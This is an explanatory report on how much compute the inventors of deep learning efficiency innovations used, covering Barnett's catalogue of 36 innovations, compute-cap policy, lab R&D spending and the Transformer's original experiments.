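# Where deep learning's efficiency innovations came from, and how much compute their inventors had

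## What counts as an efficiency innovation and as its inventors' compute

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks, large sets of adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on examples until the network does some task well. This tuning, called training, takes a great deal of arithmetic. Over the past decade, researchers have found many ways to reach the same result with less of it. Some redesigned the network, others changed the training procedure or picked better data, and many kept the mathematics the same and changed only how the chips carry it out. All of these count as efficiency innovations.

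Efficiency innovations matter for policy because many proposals for governing AI work through compute, meaning the amount of calculation. Some even call for a treaty that would keep every lab small. A compute cap legally limits the operations an actor may use or the hardware it may own. It holds back dangerous models only while they need more compute than the cap allows. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that better architectures and training methods lower that need over time.

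Nobody knows precisely how fast this decline is. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which estimates the compute behind 36 innovations, uses a figure from earlier work of about threefold a year. An informal essay from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. If a cap allows 10²⁴ operations per training run, then after three years at the threefold rate a developer could train a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations at the start, somewhat more than GPT-4 took. At the tenfold rate, the developer could train a model that would have needed 10²⁷ operations, about the size of the largest runs of 2026.

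The cap might slow innovation, because new methods come out of experiments and experiments use compute. Both projections assume instead that innovations keep arriving at the old pace. If inventing a better method takes a large cluster, a cap would also slow the progress that weakens it, but not if a good idea and eight chips are enough. The history of innovations is the best evidence on this, but "the inventors' compute" can mean several things, and the amounts can differ by orders of magnitude depending on which is meant.

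### What training involves

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its adjustable numbers are called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over a vast body of general text is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant or improve its reasoning.

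The unit for all this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (an addition or a multiplication) on decimal numbers. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition on the way to the prediction, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, another 4. With N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is therefore roughly

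C ≈ 6ND

Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) gives the example of a model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. D includes repetitions, so training on the same text twice takes twice the compute. The formula fits dense Transformers, the standard design, which use every parameter for every token. For networks that activate only some of their parameters at a time, N should count only the active ones. The formula also omits some of the computation for comparing tokens with one another, which becomes noticeable with very long texts.

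### Measuring a gain

The usual measure of an efficiency innovation is its compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain of a new training method over an old one as the number f(C) for which the new method, using C/f(C) of compute, matches what the old method achieves with C.

If the old method needs 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to bring a model's prediction error on unseen text down to a certain level, and the new method needs 1.5 × 10²¹, the gain is 4. A lab can use the new method to reach the same error with a quarter of the compute, or it can keep using 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and get a better model. If the gain is the same at that size, the old method would need 2.4 × 10²² FLOP to match the better model, and researchers call this figure the lab's effective compute.

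The definition makes f a function of C because the gain may well differ at another scale. Suppose the new method in the example needs only 3 × 10²² FLOP to match the old method at 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The gain there is 20, compared with 4 in the smaller experiment, so the innovation is scale-dependent. A group with only enough compute for the smaller experiment would measure a gain of 4 and could easily shelve the idea as a modest improvement.

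A measured gain also depends on what the new method is compared with. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that seven years after AlexNet, an influential image classifier, researchers could match its accuracy with 44 times less compute. Part of the saving came from fewer passes through the training images and part from less arithmetic per pass. But AlexNet's developers had trained it for longer than it needed. If they had stopped after 62 passes, the same calculation would have given a 30-fold gain. Multiplying the gains of separate innovations also may not give their combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements and measured a 7.9-fold gain over an older type of network, whereas multiplying the individual gains predicted 21.7-fold.

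Researchers who cannot run such experiments can sometimes use published results instead. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, look for cases where a smaller model with an enhancement beats a larger model without it. If the larger model took five times the training compute, the gain is at least 5. Ideally the two models differ only in size, data and the enhancement, but in published papers they often differ in other ways too.

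### Total operations and hardware capacity

The chips that do this arithmetic are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built them to draw images, but they suit neural networks because they carry out thousands of simple operations at once. A group's hardware capacity is the number of operations per second that all its chips can do together, measured in trillions of FLOP per second (TFLOP/s). An experiment's total FLOP is this capacity multiplied by the running time in seconds and by the utilisation, which is the share of the theoretical speed that the chips reach in practice. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other.

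A server with eight Nvidia H100s is a common unit of equipment for a small research group. One H100 can do about 990 TFLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic usual in training (Barnett rounds this to 1,000), so eight can do about 7,920 TFLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the server does about 3.17 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, or about 10²³ in a year of uninterrupted running.

The table compares this with the training compute of well-known OpenAI models. The figure for GPT-3 comes from Epoch AI and the others from Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*. They are estimates because the large companies no longer publish the details.

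| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 hours |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10²¹ | 18 days |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 210 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | almost 10²⁷ | about 10,000 years |

GPT-6 Astra may not be the largest model. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the biggest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI used 100,000 Nvidia GPUs to train its latest model, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

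The lower rows of the table overstate what the small server can do, because it is limited by memory as well as speed. Training GPT-3 in the ordinary way requires holding about 2.8 terabytes of parameters and related values in memory, but eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total. The owner would have to keep moving data to and from slower storage, and utilisation would fall far below 40%.

Some research needs many chips but very little total compute. A thousand H100s at the same utilisation perform the server's daily 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in eleven and a half minutes. Testing a new way to split a model across a thousand chips may take only those minutes, but it can't be done on eight chips, however long they run. One example of such research is ZeRO, a Microsoft method for spreading the memory load of training over many GPUs. Barnett puts its total operations at negligible and its hardware capacity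 at 50,000 TFLOP/s, equivalent to about fifty H100s.

Whether a cap limits hardware or total FLOP affects both what a lab can do and how much an innovation is worth to it. A lab with capped hardware can always run its chips for longer, and a lab with capped FLOP can rent a large cluster for a few minutes. If a programmer finds a faster way to compute exactly the same numbers and so raises utilisation from 20% to 40%, a training run still takes the same number of FLOP, and the compute-equivalent gain is 1. Under a FLOP cap, the lab gets its results sooner but cannot train a bigger model, while under a hardware cap it can do twice as much training in a year.

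### Whose compute, and spent on what

Development compute is the total FLOP used in the experiments that introduced an innovation. It is easiest to establish for the experiments the inventors published. Barnett estimates the compute for every model in the paper that introduced each method and adds up the estimates, including those for ablations, in which researchers remove or swap one component to see what it contributes.

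Papers report the experiments that worked and seldom report how many failed ideas and tuning runs came before them, so the published total is a lower bound on the compute the inventors used. The invention might have required less than that total, as Barnett also notes, because researchers with compute to spare have little reason to keep their runs small. The published total can therefore be too low an estimate of what the invention required, because it omits unreported runs, or too high, because the reported runs were larger than necessary. The papers don't give enough information to tell which error is larger.

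At the big companies, the unpublished part of this compute is probably very large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5's final training took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher. The training compute of a famous model is therefore a poor guide to how much compute its developers used to work out how to train it.

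Inventors' compute can also mean the compute they could have used. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers compared, had about 615,000. Much of this compute serves customers; in 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research. A researcher at such a company may well test an idea on eight GPUs and correctly report eight in the paper, but can also try twenty variants at once and repeat the promising ones at a hundred times the size before deciding what to write up. Someone with only eight GPUs couldn't run those extra experiments, even if both papers report the same hardware.

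Innovations also build on earlier work, which took compute of its own. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is an example. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a compressed copy of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of the original's capabilities for 3% of its training compute. The 3% is a fair account of the compute DistilBERT's developers had to use, but they also needed a finished BERT to copy. Whether to count the larger model's compute depends on the purpose. For a small lab under a future cap, the important question is whether it could still download the models and read the papers that others produced before the cap, since obtaining them would take almost no compute.

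The last type of compute, used to validate a method at large scale, is usually spent after the invention, and often by somebody else. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so developers test it at increasing sizes before they commit to an expensive run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas describes such experiments as essential before a long pre-training run, because "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". Only some of the papers in Barnett's sample include validation at large scale. Where other groups did that work later, the compute they used is reported across several publications or not at all. If no lab could train above a compute cap, no lab would need proof that a method works above it. The missing validation would then matter less than it does today, except for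 scale-dependent innovations, whose value might never be discovered.

Because of these distinctions, "industry" is a bad stand-in for "large compute". We can infer a good deal from inventors' employers about the compute they could have used, but very little about what their published experiments did use. The Transformer, the design behind nearly every current language model, came from Google. Barnett estimates that all the models in the original paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The researchers trained them on a single machine with eight P100 GPUs, whose combined capacity of 85 TFLOP/s is less than a tenth of one H100's. The eight-H100 server could repeat all of that training in under four hours. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute one part of the Transformer, came from a university group at Stanford. Barnett's figures for it are 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 2,540 TFLOP/s, about fifteen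 times the operations and thirty times the capacity used for the original Transformer paper.

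## Thirty-six innovations in open models and the compute behind them

The figures for the Transformer and FlashAttention come from a catalogue Barnett published in July 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It was the first attempt to estimate the inventors' compute for a list of innovations.

Barnett wanted methods that large models use, because a heavily cited paper may have little effect on practice. The catalogue therefore starts from two models released in 2024, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At their release they were among the best open models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and their developers had described the training in detail. Both build on earlier models, so Barnett also went through the reports on the first two Llamas and on DeepSeek-V2. A method counted if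 the developers used it or cited it as the inspiration for something they changed. This gave 24 innovations for the Llama line and 17 for DeepSeek's, with five in both, for a total of 36.

Barnett's FLOP figures add up the training runs in each original paper, and some authors supplied numbers privately. Hardware capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of that type of chip. For example, an Nvidia A100 does 312 TFLOP/s, so the 4,992 TFLOP/s listed for zero-bubble pipeline parallelism, a 2023 method, corresponds to sixteen A100s. Thirteen rows have no hardware figure.

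Barnett sorts the innovations into six categories. The counts in the last two columns come from the rows of the appendix, with eight H100s rounded to 8,000 TFLOP/s as Barnett does.

| Category | Innovations | Example | Below 10²¹ FLOP | Within eight H100s, where hardware is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | Transformer | 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | Removing duplicate lines from web text | 2 | 2 of 2 |
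| Efficiencies (cheaper training steps) | 7 | FlashAttention | 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Scaling laws (how to divide compute as models grow) | 2 | Chinchilla | 0 | none known |
| Scaling training (spreading work over many chips) | 9 | ZeRO | 7 | 2 of 9 |
| Training (the procedure and its objective) | 6 | AdamW | 1 | 1 of 1 |

Nine innovations, a quarter of the total, needed a negligible amount of FLOP. Eight are mathematically equivalent methods, which compute the same numbers as before but faster or with less memory. A few passes through a network are enough to show that such a method works. The ninth, SentencePiece, is a program for splitting text into tokens. Testing a method can take a great deal of hardware even when it uses negligible FLOP, as with ZeRO. The tests of PTD-P, which combines several ways of dividing a model among chips, used hardware capable of 479,232 TFLOP/s, the equivalent of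 1,536 A100s.

Some developers of equivalent methods trained large models anyway. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer of a network across several chips, and Barnett estimates that its experiments used 7 × 10²² FLOP. Its developers at Nvidia wanted to show that they could train models with billions of parameters, but they could have used far less compute to check that the splitting worked.

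### From minutes to years on one server

Eighteen of the 36 innovations took less than 10²¹ FLOP, and the rest took up to 3.85 × 10²³. At 40% utilisation, the eight-H100 server from the previous section would need the following times to repeat some of the published experiments.

| Innovation | What it is | Year | FLOP | Time on the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | A way of splitting rare words into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 47 minutes |
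| AdamW | A rule for adjusting parameters during training | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 hours |
| Transformer | The standard language-model architecture | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention | A faster way to compute part of the Transformer | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 days |
| Grouped-query attention | A change that saves memory when a model generates text | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 7 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | A study of how to balance model size and data | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | 384 days |
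| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention | 2024 | 1.56 × 10²³ | 570 days |
| Multi-token prediction | Training a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | 1,407 days |

The server would take about nine days to do all the published operations for the 18 innovations that used the least compute, and 15 years for all 36. The total for all 36 is roughly 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 7% of the estimate for GPT-4's training run. The 2024 work on multi-token prediction accounts for a quarter of the total.

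The five innovations that Barnett lists for both model families are byte-pair encoding, the Transformer, AdamW, ZeRO and rotary position embedding, which encodes each token's position in the text. Each took less than 10²⁰ FLOP, or under nine hours on the server, although ZeRO's developers needed many more than eight chips to test it. All five date from February 2021 or earlier, when experiments were smaller, and they had years to become standard, so this doesn't show that ideas requiring less compute spread better.

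### How many fit under a cap

Barnett then asks how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on FLOP, for instance 10²¹ a month, or on hardware. Barnett finds that a cap at the FLOP used to train GPT-2 would rule out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett therefore concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

By a more exact count from the appendix, 23 of the 36 innovations, nearly two thirds, fit within the 5 × 10²¹ FLOP that Bhatia gives for GPT-2. Barnett took GPT-2's compute from Epoch AI's database, where the estimate may be lower. Moderate changes to the cap would make little difference. Only five innovations lie between 10²¹ and 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and doubling the cap to 10²² would add one more, a study of 8-bit number formats. The next large group starts at about 6.5 × 10²².

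The hardware result is less certain because 13 of the 36 innovations have no hardware figure. Of the 23 that do, 14 fit within eight H100s, one of them exactly at the limit. Ten of the 13 without a figure used more than 10²² FLOP, which would have taken eight H100s over five weeks in each case and over a year in most. Their developers almost certainly used more hardware than that. If all ten did, at most 17 of the 36 innovations fit within eight H100s, the 14 already counted and the remaining three.

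Every innovation known to fit under the hardware cap also fits under the GPT-2-sized FLOP cap. Another seven fit under the FLOP cap but used more than eight H100s' worth of hardware. All seven concern training on many chips or with more memory than the chips have.

Barnett points out that such counts overstate the effect of compute caps, because researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner or run their hardware for longer.

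### Experiments are getting bigger

Barnett's overall count combines an early period, when most innovations used little compute, with a recent one, when most used more. Of the 15 innovations from before 2022, 14 used less than 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 8 of 13 in 2022 and 2023 and 1 of 8 in 2024.

Leaving out the nine negligible cases, Barnett estimates that the FLOP behind an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) and that hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). Computing performance per dollar has risen about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can explain only a small part of this growth, and researchers have also been spending more.

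This growth is still slower than that of notable models' compute budgets, which have grown 4.1-fold a year according to an estimate Gundlach and colleagues use. If both rates are right, the experiments behind a typical innovation have grown in absolute terms but shrunk relative to the big training runs of their time.

Barnett calculates that if the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that uses more than negligible compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware capacity will be 10⁶ TFLOP/s, or about a thousand H100s. The eight-H100 server would take ten years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Both medians are still 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025, but a cap at or below these levels could slow innovation in 2028 more than one would expect from the historical counts.

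The way innovations enter the catalogue is one reason to doubt the trend. Barnett warns that developers are likely to cite their own organisation's work, and DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3. All five date from 2024, as do the scaling laws that Meta worked out for Llama 3. Six of the eight innovations from 2024 were therefore developed by the company whose model used them, and a seventh, multi-token prediction, came from Meta and went into DeepSeek's model. Both companies had large clusters and good reason to test ideas at close to full size. A university group that developed an idea with little compute in 2024 had only months to get it into either model.

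This could have produced a rising trend by itself, but it seems to have had little effect. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the 27 FLOP figures gives growth of about 2.55-fold a year, close to Barnett's estimate. Without the six in-house innovations, the rate is about 2.4-fold a year, and the projection for the start of 2028 falls from 10²⁴ to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The small number of data points is a bigger worry, since the figures for 2024 alone differ by a factor of 140.

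Self-citation more clearly affects the breakdown by country of origin. Barnett attributes six of the 36 innovations to China, five of them DeepSeek's own, and says this probably overstates the Chinese share. A catalogue built on a different Chinese company's model would presumably have included fewer innovations from DeepSeek and more from that company.

### Universities and companies

Barnett labels seven of the 36 innovations academic and 29 industrial. The median academic innovation took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the median industrial one 1.9 × 10²¹, about 14 times as much. Excluding innovations that took negligible FLOP, the medians are 3.8 × 10²⁰ and 10²², a 27-fold difference. Of the remaining innovations, the median industrial one is about a year and a half newer than the median academic one, which at Barnett's growth rate accounts for a factor of four in this difference.

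With only seven academic cases, the medians also depend heavily on the labels, some of which are doubtful, so they can't support a precise ratio. Barnett classes LLM.int8(), a way of running large models with 8-bit numbers to save memory, as industrial. But its first author, Tim Dettmers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and another author, Luke Zettlemoyer, was both a professor there and a researcher at Meta. If LLM.int8() counts as academic, the 14-fold difference shrinks to sixfold. ZeRO-Offload, which moves part of the training work to a computer's ordinary processor and memory, also counts as industrial because of its Microsoft authors, but its first author came from the University of California, Merced. If both papers count as academic, the difference grows to twentyfold.

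Some of the labels also don't show where the hardware came from. The only academic innovation above 10²¹ FLOP is a method of finishing training on high-quality data, which came from a large collaboration that included people from Apple and the Toyota Research Institute. Context parallelism, which divides very long texts among chips, came from Berkeley, but its developers used 400,000 TFLOP/s, the equivalent of about 400 H100s, and few university groups own that much hardware.

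*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) examines who employed the inventors of an earlier generation of methods. It traces 26 innovations in the ten largest language models with public documentation as of June 2023, including Google's PaLM and Meta's first LLaMA, to the earliest paper on each, and counts how many of the ten models used each one. Google, not including its then separate lab DeepMind, originated 14 of the innovations, which had 55 adoptions in total. OpenAI originated five, with 19 adoptions, and Meta three, with 13.

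These figures leave little doubt that Google mattered most in that period, but they depend on how one divides up inventions. Three of the 26 entries come from the original Transformer paper: the general architecture, its two-part encoder-decoder form and its method of marking positions. Cottier and colleagues advise particular caution with these results because their choice of innovations and origins is somewhat arbitrary. If they had left out prompting a model with examples, which they credit to OpenAI, Meta would have ranked ahead of OpenAI.

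The study can't show what universities contributed either, because it leaves out every innovation whose authors all worked at universities. Adam, the optimiser that AdamW modifies, is excluded for this reason. A single company affiliation was enough for inclusion. LayerNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, counts as Google's, although two of its three authors worked at the University of Toronto and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, divided his time between Toronto and Google.

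Only four of the 26 innovations are also among Barnett's 36: the Transformer, rotary position embedding, the Chinchilla scaling laws and SwiGLU (a small change to the Transformer's layers). The lists differ partly because Cottier and colleagues included post-training and prompting methods, while Barnett included many methods for running the calculations on hardware. Both lists show that companies originated most of what large models used, but only Barnett's data show that this often took very little compute.

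### The compute that papers don't report

Both studies rely on what researchers chose to publish, and company researchers may not be free to describe their hardware. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026), for example, describes an automated search for better models and training methods. Each complete search for a pre-training method took "thousands" of GPU-hours, including the evaluations, but company policy did not allow an exact figure. Unusually, the total includes the candidates that the search rejected, but "thousands" could mean anything from about five days to about seven weeks on eight GPUs.

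The best evidence on the leading companies' unreported experiments is their spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Press reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion. The reports came from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the figures include projections for the rest of the year.

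Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, meaning the runs that directly produced the models OpenAI released or announced. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the probable number of GPUs (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the probable length of the run (90 to 165 days) and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. For the other models, it converted a range of FLOP into GPU-hours. It estimated that the final runs together cost about half a billion dollars.

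Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. They compared this with two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute over a year, 22.6% of it on final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. Most of the uncertainty in MiniMax's share comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

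A company that can copy the leaders' findings should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of its compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

Besides research into new methods, the remaining 77 to 90% includes generating synthetic training data, trial runs before training a large model, and models that the companies never released. This range is a share of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the FLOP is probably smaller.

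Even so, all the FLOP in Barnett's catalogue would cost only about $2 million to $8 million at the prices and utilisation rates that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion on research and development compute outside final runs in 2024 alone. Only some of that money went to methods comparable with Barnett's 36, and nobody outside the company knows how much, or how many of the ideas failed.

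If each of the 27 innovations with more than negligible FLOP really took ten times the published amount, the number that fit under a GPT-2-sized cap would fall from 23 to 15. The factor of ten is only illustrative, since no one has measured the ratio of actual to published compute for individual innovations. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find it.

Spending has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, and puts Anthropic's spending that year at $4.1 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing and related infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, including what it needs to serve customers. Barnett's sample excludes closed models like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. It includes a closed lab's invention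 only if the lab published it and Meta or DeepSeek then adopted it. One example is fill-in-the-middle training, OpenAI's method for teaching a model to complete a gap in a text.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that leading labs publish how they allocate their compute. It has also released a snapshot of its own allocation. If other labs did the same, outsiders could at least compare how much compute each lab uses for experiments.

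### Earlier work and later stages

Fill-in-the-middle training has two rows in the catalogue. OpenAI's original experiments took 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek's later validation took 8.6 × 10²². Multi-token prediction also has two rows, one for Meta's original work and one for DeepSeek's version of it, so the 36 rows contain about 34 separate ideas. When research builds on earlier research, Barnett's method leaves the earlier compute out of the later row. DeepSeek's row for multi-token prediction comes to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP and doesn't include the 3.85 × 10²³ that Meta had already used. A group starting without Meta's results might have needed both amounts.

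Barnett restricted the catalogue to pre-training, so it leaves out post-training innovations. He suggests that these may have needed less compute, because post-training used much less than pre-training. He notes that this may change as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. An extended catalogue could cover DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained this way, and Tülu 3, an openly documented set of post-training methods. The page that Barnett's institute keeps for the study mentions no such extension.

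Barnett also proposed comparing the compute each innovation required with its benefit, since the counts give a minor refinement the same weight as the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues have since estimated some of these benefits. They extrapolate that the move to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and data account for most of the efficiency gains in language models between 2017 and 2023. The published Transformer experiments would take three and a half hours on eight H100s, and the Chinchilla experiments would take more than a year on the same hardware.

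## The Transformer and other architectures first tested on a few GPUs

A network's architecture is the pattern of calculations that turns its input into its output. To test a new architecture, researchers can train small models of the old and new designs on the same data and see which makes fewer errors. If the better design stays better as models grow, a small comparison is enough to find it. The published Transformer experiments were comparisons of this type.

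The models need only be good enough for a real difference to stand out from chance. In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017), Britz, Goldie and colleagues trained each translation network four times from different random starting values. They scored the networks in BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a machine's translations match human ones. Networks with one type of memory unit averaged 22.22 and networks with another averaged 21.78. Repeated runs of the same design had a standard deviation below 0.1, so four runs of each were plenty to tell the two apart.

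### Recurrent networks and the first attention mechanism

Before 2017, most translation networks were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a sentence one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it, the hidden state. At each position t it calculates the new state from the current token and the previous state:

hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

The most successful version, long short-term memory (LSTM), uses learned gates to control how much of the old state to keep. Sepp Hochreiter of the Technical University of Munich and Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA, a small institute in Lugano, published it in 1997.

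A typical neural translator of 2014 used one recurrent network to compress the source sentence into a single list of numbers and a second to write the translation from that list. These translators did badly on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept the hidden state at every source word. Before the second network writes a word, a small scoring network rates how relevant each source position is. The ratings become weights that add up to 1, and the second network receives the weighted average of the states, a method called attention.

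Bahdanau worked at a university in Bremen, and Cho and Bengio at one in Montréal. They trained each model for about five days. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the English–French score from 17.82 to 26.75. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, a model with attention scored 21.50.

Their system was still recurrent, which made it slow to train. The state at the fiftieth word depends on the state at the forty-ninth, so a computer has to work through the sentence in order, however many chips it has. Noam Shazeer, who worked on LSTMs at Google, describes a second problem in The Batch's *AI Transformed*. Chips do arithmetic much faster than they fetch numbers from memory, so when they multiply a single token's numbers by a matrix of parameters, they spend 99% of the time reading the matrix. Processing many tokens together reduces the reading time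 per token, because the chip can use each parameter many times after fetching it once.

### How the Transformer calculates attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In the Transformer, every token in a sentence can draw information directly from every other token. In "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", for example, the network needs "river" to work out which kind of bank is meant (Google Research, *Transformer*, blog post, 2017).

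The network first multiplies each token's numbers by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much weight one token gives another, and values hold the information that passes between them. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The calculation has four steps:

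1. QKᵀ compares every query with every key. For each pair, it multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products. A sentence of n tokens gives an n × n table of scores.
2. The network divides the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. The original models had 64, so they divided by 8. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the scores have variance dₖ, so longer keys produce larger scores. Very large scores would put nearly all the weight on one token and leave almost no error signal to learn from.
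3. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If "bank" has scores of 3 for "river", 1 for "arrived" and 0 for "the", and we ignore the other words, the weights are about 84%, 11% and 4%.
4. Multiplying by V gives each token the weighted average of the values.

Each layer does this eight times in parallel with different learned matrices. The queries, keys and values have 64 entries each instead of the full 512, so the eight calculations together take about as much compute as one at full size. A small ordinary network then processes each token separately. Because attention by itself ignores word order, the Transformer also adds numbers that mark each token's position.

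For a sequence of n tokens, each represented by d numbers, a self-attention layer takes on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd². For a sentence of 50 tokens and d = 512, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence. It can also process all positions at once during training. But doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of operations in attention, so very long texts require a lot of computation.

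### Seventeen days on one machine

Vaswani and colleagues used their machine with eight P100s to train English–German models on about 4.5 million sentence pairs and English–French models on 36 million.

| | Base model | Big model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 65 million | 213 million |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Training time | 12 hours | 3.5 days |
| GPU-hours | 96 | 672 |
| Training compute in the paper (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
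| English–German BLEU | 27.3 | 28.4 |
| English–French BLEU | 38.1 | 41.8 |

The best earlier English–German score, 26.36, came from an ensemble, a group of networks that translate jointly. The base model beat that score after half a day of training. For English–French, the paper gives the big model's score as 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another. Both are higher than the best earlier score from a single network (40.56), but only 41.8 is higher than the best from an ensemble (41.29).

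*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) uses these results to estimate a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50. It compares the Transformer with ensembles, which use several times the compute of one network for a small improvement. The best earlier single network for English–German translation used about six times the compute of the base Transformer and scored 1.3 points lower, so a sixfold gain is a safer minimum for this task.

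The paper also reports 18 variations on the base model. Using one attention calculation per layer instead of eight lowered the score by 0.9. Leaving out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it memorises less, lowered it by 1.2. Replacing fixed position markers with learned ones changed it by 0.1, which could easily be chance. If each variation took 12 hours, like the base model, one machine could have trained all 18 in nine days. It could have trained the base and big models for the two language pairs in another eight, for a total of about 17 days.

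Barnett's total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all the models in "Attention Is All You Need" is roughly what the usual formula, 6ND, gives. For the big model, the formula gives only about 10¹⁹, because each parameter is applied to about 25,000 tokens per step. The paper's own estimate for that model is 2.3 × 10¹⁹, so two big models would already exceed Barnett's total. That estimate multiplies training time by 9.5 TFLOP/s per GPU, close to the chip's maximum of 10.6, and so assumes almost perfect utilisation.

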